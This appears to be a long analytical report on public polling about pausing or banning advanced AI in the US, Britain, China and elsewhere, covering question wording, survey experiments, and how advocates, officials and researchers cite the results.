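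One possible explanation is that some people may never have thought about other countries, and learn from the question that a pause at home would not stop AI abroad. In that case the effect should be concentrated among people who had not been thinking about China. Many Americans already believe that China is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was, among both men and women and in both parties. Telling people who already believe this that China might take the lead gives them little new information. A pollster could start the survey by asking who is ahead and compare how far each group's answers move, although only about 190 people in a group of 1,570 would be likely to say the United States.

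The second is a partisan cue. President Trump now argues that a slowdown would benefit China, and some Republicans may adopt the argument, and some Democrats reject it, because it is his. The New Majority Project's poll is slight evidence against this. Support for the fastest development rose by 15 points among voters in the project's "New Majority" and by 14 points overall. Unless nearly everyone in the sample belonged to that group, the other voters must have moved almost as far (about 12 points if the group made up 70% of the sample). But the poll predates Trump's return to office and the debate over a slowdown.

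To test the cue today, a pollster would attribute the same sentence about China to Trump, to a prominent Democrat, or to nobody, at random. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) used a related design in an experiment on civil liberties, giving 3,281 Americans vignettes of potential conflict with China. The idea was that people may accept the erosion of liberties if politicians of their own party call for it in the name of national security. To detect a five-point difference between the parties in how far their answers shift, a test of this kind for a pause would need about 3,100 Republicans and as many Democrats for each wording.

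The third explanation is fear of loss. Many psychologists think people weigh losing something more heavily than failing to gain it, so "America would lose its lead" could put people off a pause more than "China would take the lead", though both describe the same outcome. A survey could test this by randomly assigning people to read one sentence or the other. The wish to win and the fear of a rival are partly separate in survey data. Sargent and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between how important people thought American leadership was and how much they worried about Chinese leadership, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

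The last possible explanation is that people change their minds about what the pause would achieve. A person who supports a pause to prevent a catastrophe may see no point in it if China will build the dangerous system anyway, even if she doesn't care about American leadership. The three-group design cannot separate this from fear of losing the lead, because a Chinese pause would remove both objections. Separating them requires another version of the question, in which China continues but is so far behind that America would keep its lead throughout the pause. If support recovered, fear of losing the lead had been driving people away. If it stayed low, they had probably decided that the pause would not make them safer.

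Zhang and Zu ran a pilot with 199 Americans for *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, which is unconnected with Zhang and Dafoe's study. They described a technology, randomly varying how advanced it was and whether it came from the United States, a friendly country or a competitor, and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 when it was American, 2.9 when it came from a friendly country and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. To learn why the country of origin affected support, they also asked how the technology would affect security risks, dependence on other countries and competition, among other things. Asking people for their reasons is easier than testing those reasons by experiment, but it gives weaker evidence.

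The pilot is too small to trace such paths reliably, and the researchers planned about 2,200 participants each in the United States and China. But with a sample of any size, respondents who have turned against a pause for partisan reasons may say that it would not work, because that is a more respectable reason. Varying the reason at random, as with the sentence about America keeping its lead, therefore gives better evidence than asking respondents about it.

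Existing experiments do little to distinguish the possible reasons why words about rivals change people's answers. In the before-and-after poll, thinking about Chinese leadership changed people's answers by similar amounts across political groups, which is mild evidence against a partisan cue. But the results would have been the same whether respondents had learned something, feared losing the lead or come to think limits useless. Zhang and Dafoe's war messages come closest to separating the effect of information from the effect of its presentation, because two groups read the same facts and only one reacted. The conservative men in the focus groups wanted an agreement that would bind China, which fits both the fear of losing the lead and the belief that restraint at home would be futile.

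## Opinion in Britain, Europe, China and elsewhere

In October 2023, YouGov found that 60% of British adults favoured an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, a proposal no known American poll has covered. Pollsters outside the United States have asked about halting AI less often than American ones, and mostly in Britain. There is much less polling from continental Europe. In China, whose behaviour is the main worry in the American trade-off questions, there is almost no polling about a pause.

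### British polls on bans and treaties

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned the treaty poll. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 78% also supported a global watchdog for AI and 8% opposed one. The treaty question asked about joint action to ban one kind of AI, so support for it does not imply support for a general pause or for a ban by Britain alone. The question as ControlAI reports it does not name the countries that would sign, so it is unclear whether respondents pictured China among them.

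YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, mostly about British law. Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI. Support was 63% for prohibiting systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, 75% for prohibiting systems that can escape their environments, and 87% for requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. At least 27% of the sample therefore wanted proof of safety but did not favour the ban on smarter-than-human AI, much as many Americans prefer guardrails to a halt. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", a phrase that could mean either stopping development or slowing it down. Neither account of the poll mentions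 a rival country.

The same share of Britons backed a national ban in 2025 as backed a treaty in 2023. This is weak evidence about whether Britons care if a ban is national or international, because the two polls were 15 months apart and neither mentioned any drawbacks of the proposal. A split-sample experiment could compare the two proposals properly.

A 2024 poll by the London firm Public First did mention a drawback. *What does the public think about AI* (Dupont, Ali et al., 2024) describes a forced choice much like the American trade-off questions. Britain could either develop AI rapidly so as to have "the world's most powerful systems", or put responsible development first, even if that meant a slower pace and a country such as China moving ahead. The responsible option drew 43% and the rapid one 39%. If the sample was about 2,000, the margin of error on that gap is roughly four points,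 so the two sides were close to level.

ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a press release from an American think tank that favours innovation, presented this as similar support for responsible development and for staying at the frontier. That is a fair summary of the percentages, but the question gave a slower pace and a Chinese lead as drawbacks of the responsible option and mentioned no danger from the rapid one. The disagreement also cut across parties and demographic groups, whereas in America Republicans have usually been more willing than Democrats to press ahead.

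The same report includes the least popular version of a halt in any British poll. Respondents could say that each policy on a list should happen now, might be needed later, or was a bad idea. Only 17% wanted to ban new research into AI now, and 40% called it a bad idea, although about half were open to a ban at some point. It was the only policy on the list that more people rejected than wanted immediately. The gap between that 17% and the 60% in ControlAI's 2025 poll is not evidence of a change in opinion, because the two polls asked about very different bans. ControlAI's question concerned smarter-than-human AI, which did not yet exist, whereas a ban on new research would stop work on cancer scans and translation software. In Public First's survey, 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading laboratories were trying.

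Britons also support international institutions for AI. In the 2024 survey, 68% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security right away, 61% wanted regular global conferences, and 65% wanted to ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments. The first two measures could help run a coordinated pause, while the export ban would keep technology from some of the countries that would need to agree to it.

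### Later British polls

Two later studies came with statements that the British public does not want AI to stop or slow down. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which used a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, says the public "isn't asking anyone to stop". The full report, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, also describes a public that is worried about AI and wants it controlled. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports Opinium fieldwork from April 2026, in which more people were negative about AI than positive and many were undecided. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* says Elena Simperl of King's College London concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better.

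These conclusions are hard to reconcile with the January 2025 poll unless people distinguish sharply between AI in general and superintelligence. They may well do so, since someone can want both better AI in hospitals and a ban on machines that outthink people. But the main findings from King's are about the economy. Six in ten respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. Neither figure shows how fast respondents want AI to be developed, just as the American "too fast" results don't show that people want a pause.

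### Several countries at once

No known survey has put the same question about an AI pause to people in several countries. The closest international surveys are about rules for AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, a survey of nine countries that the British government commissioned before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reports widespread support for safety testing. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of polling from many countries, found general support for international governance of AI but low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to carry it out.

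The most detailed evidence about international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey firm Dynata recruited respondents from its online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed AI regulations, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would make them, and whether they would regulate AI at the national or the international level.

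Across all seven countries, respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points and international rules over national ones by about 3. These gaps understate how often each feature won when respondents could choose on it, because both proposals had the same feature in about 43% of pairs. Counting only the other 57% raises the 3-point gap to about 5 points (3 / 0.57), so international proposals won about 53 times in 100 against national ones. Safety proposals won about 61 times in 100 against innovation proposals.

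| Country | Safety or innovation | International or national |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | International |
| China | No statistically clear preference | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |

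Preferences in the seven-country experiment of December 2025.

Respondents preferred international rules in five of the seven countries surveyed. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most to a coordinated pause. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views follow their country's competitive position, as other researchers have found for trade and the environment. That is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it, and these two differ from the other five in many other ways, including how freely people can answer a survey.

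Before the experiment, respondents rated how far their country should work with others to solve global problems, "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who favoured more cooperation were more likely to choose international rules for AI, while left–right ideology made no difference. For many people, a preference for international AI rules seems to come from a general view of cooperation that they would also apply to issues such as fishing or tax. Persuading them that AI is dangerous might not change that preference much. Support for international rules was also stronger in questions about warfare, where the harm most obviously crosses borders.

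The experiment did not include a halt to AI development as an option, and its international proposals did not say which countries would take part. "International" was especially ambiguous for Germans, because the European Union's AI Act already sets common rules for its members. Germans who chose an international proposal may have been thinking of the EU, the United Nations or an agreement that included China.

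*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how people's views of the international order and trust in major powers might affect their attitudes to military AI. It uses an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, conducted in January 2026. Jungherr and his colleagues reasoned that people might feel a greater need for military AI if they thought the international order could not prevent conflicts, or if they distrusted a major power. They found some support for the second idea. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more in favour of military AI, as were Britons and Americans who trusted the United States.

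People who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents think their own country needs military AI because it is dangerous. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, by contrast, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety to innovation. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but people who fear AI could favour restraint when asked about rules and still want their country to acquire it when asked about enemies. Campaigners who frighten people about AI without offering an agreement that binds enemy countries might therefore win less support for a pause than they expect.

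Respondents in every country, including China, were least willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force. In these studies, that is the closest American and Chinese respondents come to agreeing on something AI should not do.

### Chinese respondents and censorship

Only one known survey has asked people across China about a pause. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports 566 people's answers to an anonymous online questionnaire in the weeks after the March 2023 open letter. The center is a Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi, a professor at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the Jamestown Foundation, 27.4% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all large AI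 models.

These respondents were not typical, since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models". Their support for the pause is also hard to interpret because it would mainly have bound American laboratories. In April 2023 no Chinese company had a system as strong as GPT-4, so a halt to anything stronger would have given Chinese laboratories time to catch up. A pause on all large models would have stopped Chinese developers too, and it drew about a fifth as much support. Respondents may have thought the broader pause excessive, or they may have preferred one that mostly restrained American laboratories, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

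The Jamestown Foundation's survey of students at elite Chinese universities found less support for a pause than the 51% and 69% in the American polls of spring 2023. Readers of its forum version, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, asked how candid the students had been. Their answers were anonymous, but to be paid they had to submit their IDs on WeChat, the messaging app most people in China use. Someone involved in the survey replied that the students had seemed entirely relaxed about it. They could still have given safe answers, as people often do even when they aren't afraid.

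Chinese respondents also took part in the larger academic surveys. In the seven-country experiment, the 2,036 Chinese participants were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, favoured government authority over company self-regulation, and preferred national rules to international ones. These views resemble their government's approach, which combines rapid development with central control. Respondents may have kept to the official position out of caution, absorbed it from state-controlled media, or reached the same view independently. The influence of state media is harder to correct for than caution, because a respondent who has never read an argument for pausing AI will answer honestly but might answer differently in a freer country.

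Chinese respondents may answer cautiously when a survey asks directly whether outside rules should bind China, because the question is politically delicate. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents instead chose between two packages of features. Only about one pair in seven differed only in whether the rules were national or international, so few choices clearly revealed a respondent's view on sovereignty, and respondents had less reason to be cautious. The Chinese preference for national rules is therefore probably more trustworthy than a direct rating would have been.

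Researchers can hide individual answers better with a list experiment. Half the respondents read three harmless statements, and the other half read the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should stop building more powerful AI even if America continues". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody can tell who they are. The method needs a much larger sample than a direct question to be equally precise. With 1,000 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000.

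Comparing randomly chosen groups also helps. If caution lowers stated support for a pause by ten points in every group, the survey understates support but still accurately measures the difference between a group told that America would continue and a group told that America would stop. But caution could distort that difference if it affected one group more than the other, for example if respondents felt safer endorsing a pause that bound the United States.

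Nobody has yet done this with a question about a pause, so Chinese public opinion on a reciprocal pause has not been measured. Larger surveys do not fill the gap. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries besides the United States, but not China. The gap weakens claims about what "people everywhere" want. It matters less for the Chinese government's decision to sign than it would in a democracy, because that government does not face competitive elections.

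### What a unilateral pause means in a smaller AI power

American and Chinese developers build most of the leading AI systems. If the United States stopped alone, the whole field would slow down, and the country might lose its lead. Britain is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, but the laboratory's owner is American, and no British-owned developer is among the leaders. To illustrate this imbalance with invented numbers, suppose that developers trained 50 very powerful systems in a year, 30 in America, 18 in China and two in Britain. An American halt would remove 60% of them, while a British halt would remove 4%, or none if the engineers moved to California.

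Britain would also lose less from a halt, because it has no lead in AI to give up. Britons could still use American chatbots, since a pause on building new systems does not ban the use of foreign ones. The country would lose some research jobs and investment, and perhaps a say in how the technology develops.

Support for a ban can therefore mean different things in Britain and the United States. A US ban could do much of what its American supporters want, but a British ban on smarter-than-human AI could do little to protect Britons from a system built in Texas. Britons who support one may really be expressing a wish that everybody would stop, and they have more reason than Americans to want a treaty. British campaigners seem to have drawn this conclusion, since Woolley's parliamentary petition, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, asks the government to pursue a global agreement rather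 than a national ban.

People in smaller AI powers have reason to prefer international rules, because their governments can do little alone. Opinion there reflects this only partly. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents in all five countries other than America and China preferred international rules, but only slightly, and smaller countries often favour international rules on other subjects for the same reason.

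Public First's trade-off question points the other way. Britons divided almost evenly, as Americans did when Politico asked them about slowing down, even though Britain has no lead for China to take. The wording may partly explain this, since it implied that Britain could have the world's most powerful systems if it hurried. The reasons people gave in their own words suggest another explanation, which is that people can fear dependence on other countries even if their own has never led. Several who wanted to stay at the frontier feared economic decline, and others feared relying on foreign technology, including a man of 61 who was worried about countries with "subversive intentions". One man wrote that the United States needed to be the leader to keep the world safe. He may have been an American whose answer was mixed in from the parallel US survey, or a Briton who regarded the American lead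 as his own.

In the nine-country study, distrust of Russia was associated with support for military AI in Europe, which suggests that a question about falling behind China leaves out the country many Finns or Germans worry about most. Russia is not a leader in building AI, so fear of it gives Europeans a reason to want AI weapons but little reason to oppose a pause on more powerful general systems.

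Australians, whose country is even further from the frontier, share Americans' preference for a middle way. Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that the most popular approach was regulation that balanced safety and innovation. When the foundation removed that option and made people choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones. The foundation campaigns for safer AI, so it has an interest in that figure being high. The result is not evidence that opinion in a country with little to lose differs from opinion in one with a lead, because majorities of Americans also choose rules over almost none.

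No known British poll has asked whether Britain should ban smarter-than-human AI even if the United States and China kept developing it. Support might hold up surprisingly well, because Britain would give up little, or it might collapse once people realised how little the ban would achieve.

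## How advocates and officials have used the results

Politicians, campaign groups, think tanks and scholars quote polls about slowing or stopping AI, often making claims that go beyond the question respondents answered. Supporters of a pause have quoted polls the most, and since September 2026 they have been able to cite one about a specific bill.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and its poll

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligent AI and pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up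 to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The domestic pause would be unilateral, beginning at once and ending when the agency was ready, whatever China did. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls, but only to prevent superintelligence. It does not make the pause depend on other countries or ask them to join, so it would give voters who want America and China to pause together only part of what they want.

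The permanent ban is wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale.

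Six days later, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress reported that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. It polled more than 1,300 people and found support among 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. Common Dreams only paraphrases the question, describing it as being about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs. The paraphrase doesn't mention China or the international agreements, so it is unclear whether respondents read anything about other countries or any argument against the bill.

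Unless the full question contained more, it asked about two policies at once and did not mention a rival. Its result is almost the same as the 67% support Verasight found for a pause until stronger regulations existed, a similar end condition. Respondents were also judging an outline, because Sanders and Casar did not formally unveil the bill until 23 September. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that day that the bill would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Prison terms and a new cabinet department might have reduced Republican support for the bill somewhat.

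The poll is good evidence that the proposal is popular when voters first hear of it, but it can't show that they would accept a pause while China continued. Supporters can answer that Sanders wants to stop superintelligence "at home and around the world" and has written that aim into the bill. That answers the charge that he has forgotten about China, but it isn't evidence of what respondents assumed. Some supporters are concerned about a race within the United States, which an American law could stop. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan who wants a pause on both AI models and data centres, blamed the market-share competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

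### Worry about AI as evidence for a pause

Most of the polls that Sanders cites are about worry or regulation. In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he cites a Quinnipiac University Poll finding that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. That finding was about people's daily lives, and in the same survey Americans were divided about AI's effect on health care. He also cites the 74% who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. These figures support his conclusion that Congress must act, but they do not show that people prefer a pause to stricter rules.

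In May 2026 Sanders cited a figure of 97% in favour of AI safety regulation, which BeInCrypto used in its headline, *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The figure comes from Gallup and counts everyone who agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind, so it could easily include opponents of the pause. Digital Today reports that in the same remarks he cited one poll in which 70% said AI was moving too fast and another, by Politico, in which 44% did.

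Sanders has also treated opposition to data centres as opposition to AI development. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Sanders's office described the moratorium as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In a Senate speech in early December he called for a law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters had just passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres, and that Sanders called this "an unmistakable message".

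Votes against data centres are clear evidence of opposition to the buildings, but a person can cast one because of noise, water use or electricity bills and still be happy for companies to train better models in another state. The AI Policy Institute found that opposition fell when a local centre came with AI safety rules, so some of it does concern AI itself. Sanders's own case for the ban depends less on public opinion than his speeches suggest. He told the Senate that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry", an argument whose strength doesn't depend on the polls.

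In April 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told lawmakers in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". None of the polls it lists supports that. The closest is a Future of Life Institute poll in which 57% rejected the development of "expert-level" AI under current conditions. That 57% combines 17% who thought nobody should ever build it and 40% who wanted a halt until someone proved it safe. The memo also says its findings are consistent across dozens of polls over the past decade, but it lists 24 items, none older than December 2021.

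Public Citizen's memo omits important findings from the polling it cites. It quotes five findings from Gallup's 2025 survey, including that 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but not that 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. From the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 polling, it quotes 73% support for safety requirements and 7% for no regulation. The memo claims support for "aggressive regulation or prohibition", but it leaves out the institute's result from the same month that only 20% preferred a ban to safety mandates.

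Some omissions in Public Citizen's memo weaken its case. Under the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development", taken almost word for word from Balara's headline for Fox News, the memo does not mention that the poll's alternative to going slow was rapid development to keep a lead over China. Including that would have answered opponents much better than the figure alone. Public Citizen can fairly reply that it links to each poll, and that pollsters with very different clients, among them Fox News and an industry-friendly think tank, found majorities for caution. The memo's list of polls does support the claim that Americans want more regulation.

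ControlAI has been more careful in Britain. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and 60% of respondents in its 2023 poll backed a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, but the poll's headline claimed only that voters favoured regulation. The treaty question also matches the global agreement that British campaigners now ask Parliament for. The 2025 figure of 73% for "halting the quick development of superintelligence" is poor evidence of support for a halt because the wording is ambiguous.

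### Standards instead of a ban

In June 2026, 63% of respondents chose a temporary ban over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute interprets that figure as a rejection of unregulated AI and concludes that voters want mandatory standards.

This is the best-supported claim that any of these groups makes, because the institute asked the same people about the competing policies. But it overstates how hard the test was. The report on the survey describes the central questions as offering regulation "with the counterargument attached". However, the AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire shows that the items on guardrails, the ban and no regulation described each policy without giving arguments against it, such as that guardrails might cost money, delay products or help China. Where the survey did include opponents' arguments, support for oversight was usually lower than the 78% who chose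 guardrails over no regulation. For example, it was 59% for national-security testing and 65% for a formal review before release.

Supporters of a pause can also complain that the question was worded as if guardrails would work. The institute can reply that it published every question with its results, so anyone can check its interpretation, and that respondents preferred oversight by at least five to two in all eight wordings it compared.

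The AI Policy Institute's purpose limits its neutrality. Its *New Polling*, on voters in eight battleground states, describes the institute's mission as teaching policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies for laws to provide that oversight. Polling Georgia, Michigan and North Carolina in an election year is a good way to get senators' attention. Another large battleground poll found overwhelming support for a federal AI agency and a government safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The newspaper also reported the industry's warning that such rules could put the country behind China.

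American trade unions have also preferred rules to a halt. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that voters in the two states backed safety measures over winning the AI race. It also quoted Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, as saying that "data centers will be built". Someone who takes that view can cite polls against the technology companies without wanting to stop construction, which provides work for union members.

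### Opponents and the China argument

Officials who oppose strict rules mostly make strategic arguments. According to Change Research, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that regulation risks giving up America's technological lead. In September 2026, Trump made the same objection to a slowdown. None of the three cites a poll in these accounts.

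Change Research presents its results as an answer to Trump, Cruz and Sacks, since most voters chose stricter rules even when the question mentioned losing the lead in AI. The officials predict that regulation would make the US lose its lead, and a poll can't show whether they are right. This one measures whether voters would accept that outcome. If the officials are right and voters are willing to accept the loss, the disagreement is over how much the lead is worth, and elected politicians would have to explain why they value it more than the public does. The firm concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and choose safety when they have to choose.

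TIME cited the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll as evidence that voters disagreed with chief executives and lobbyists who used China as an argument against regulating AI. The cautious option in that poll included protection from foreign adversaries, so the poll was a weak test of that argument.

Opponents have quoted polls against Cruz more often than he has quoted them himself. The campaign group Demand Progress cited several in opposing a measure of his that it said would let AI companies bypass regulation. In one, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The questions differ in more than the mention of slower progress, but the 22-point gap is a reason to be cautious about quoting only the larger number.

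America's New Majority Project is one of the few opponents of AI restrictions to have published polling about them. After testing the message, it tells allies under the heading "How to use this data" that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions" on American AI, but warns that rapid development is still a minority position. The project leads with the finding that a plurality saw Chinese leadership as a greater danger than rapid development at home, but this was the view of 43% of respondents and just 23% of the youngest generation. Opponents who follow this advice would tell voters about the threat from China without claiming that most Americans want rapid development.

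On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The AI Policy Institute had offered voters a similar choice in June, and 65% preferred a required safety review, while 22% preferred a voluntary one. In a poll taken two weeks before the announcement, *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% said they prioritised safety in AI and 12% innovation, while 55% thought that Trump put innovation first. The question asked people to choose between two words without mentioning the drawbacks of either, so it probably exaggerates the gap between Trump and the public, but even Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%.

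Some opponents of a slowdown describe the choice as one between coalitions. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Daniel Castro, Center for Data Innovation, 2026) contrasts progressives and populists who want to "constrain the pace of AI development" with pragmatists in both parties who want to strengthen American leadership. This division may describe Congress well, but it fits voters poorly, since at least 59% of Gallup's respondents wanted both the safety rules and an American lead in AI.

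Objections about China also come from Sanders's own side of the Senate. Senator John Fetterman called the data-centre moratorium "China First", and Senator Mark Warner also objected to it. Neither relied on polling, and their criticism is fair because the moratorium applied only to the United States. Supporters of a treaty can reply that this criticism does not apply to their proposal. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The statement he was criticising called for a prohibition but did not propose that America act alone.

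### Public concern in a model of two rival states

Scholars have used polls to argue that a joint halt is becoming more realistic. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reject the common claim that each country gains by racing whatever the other does. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be ruinous for both. The model also includes the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win, the winner's advantage over the loser, each state's chance of winning when both choose alike, and how much racing speeds a state up.

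If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

If the states are evenly matched (P = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B is 1.5 (the value in the researchers' first example), the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good should join a mutual pause but not pause alone. Between the thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

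Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the thresholds because the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they use public opinion as part of their evidence. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, roughly 60% support for a six-month pause, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% said AI threatened humanity.

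These polls all date from 2023, so they can't show a rise. The paper also treats a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the Future of Life Institute's finding of 64% support for a halt until AI is safe, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll came more than two years earlier and asked whether AI was a threat. The six-month question did not mention rivals, so the answers don't show which of the two thresholds the public has in mind. The paper also uses "pause" differently from pollsters. In its model, a state that pauses can still win the race, because pausing means taking every precaution and giving up speed, which is closer to what pollsters call careful development.

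Roussel and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from public concern to government action. They concede that public concern does not necessarily change policy, and they list among their model's limits that it treats each country as a single rational actor, although presidents also have elections to win. They reply that governments did act, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the new national safety institutes. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, while public concern remained high. The mathematics is compatible with their modest conclusion that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than is commonly assumed", but the polls add little support for it.

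### Who pays for the polls

Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and commissioned the 64% poll. They disclose this on the first page, and a Flemish public research fund paid for the work. Advocacy groups often sponsor polls in this field. ControlAI paid for the British polls about banning superintelligence, the AI Policy Institute runs its own polls, and the New Majority Project is effectively the polling arm of a conservative campaign.

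The headline figures do not show much distortion by sponsors. When the alternative to a pause was doing nothing, support was 63% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% in the Future of Life Institute's and 68% in Data for Progress's. All three groups have reasons to want a high number, but Verasight, which paid for its own poll and has no evident stake, got 67%. When respondents could choose something milder, the AI Policy Institute published a lower figure for a halt (21%) than Quinnipiac University (30%). Sponsors can also publish results that hurt them, as the New Majority Project did when it reported that 66% of Americans wanted limits on rapid development. Such findings deserve extra weight because the sponsor had no reason to engineer them.

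Sponsorship probably has more effect on which questions get asked. A group that wants a ban has little reason to ask whether people would keep it if China went ahead, and a group that wants speed has little reason to ask about a pause that China would join. Questions that would trouble either group can therefore go unasked without anyone falsifying anything. Sponsors may also withhold unwelcome results, and nobody knows how many polls have been withheld. An organisation with no position on AI would be better placed to ask about both cases in a single survey.

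### A low priority, and cautious Democrats

Politicians have less to fear from these majorities than their size would imply, because few people choose candidates based on AI. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options. Artificial intelligence was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of another 2%, while cost of living was first or second for 45%. In a September poll, AI came last of 13 issues.

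Yet in May nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent (40%) or very urgent (37%) for the government to address AI regulation, as Balara reported. The two results are compatible because people can call every issue urgent when asked about urgency, but have to weigh AI against rent and wages when given a list. Headlines can blur this difference, as when Mousicos reported opposition to superintelligence under the heading that it could affect how Americans voted the next week. People who oppose superintelligence may not vote on that basis, so a candidate who ignored the 58% who opposed it might lose very few of them.

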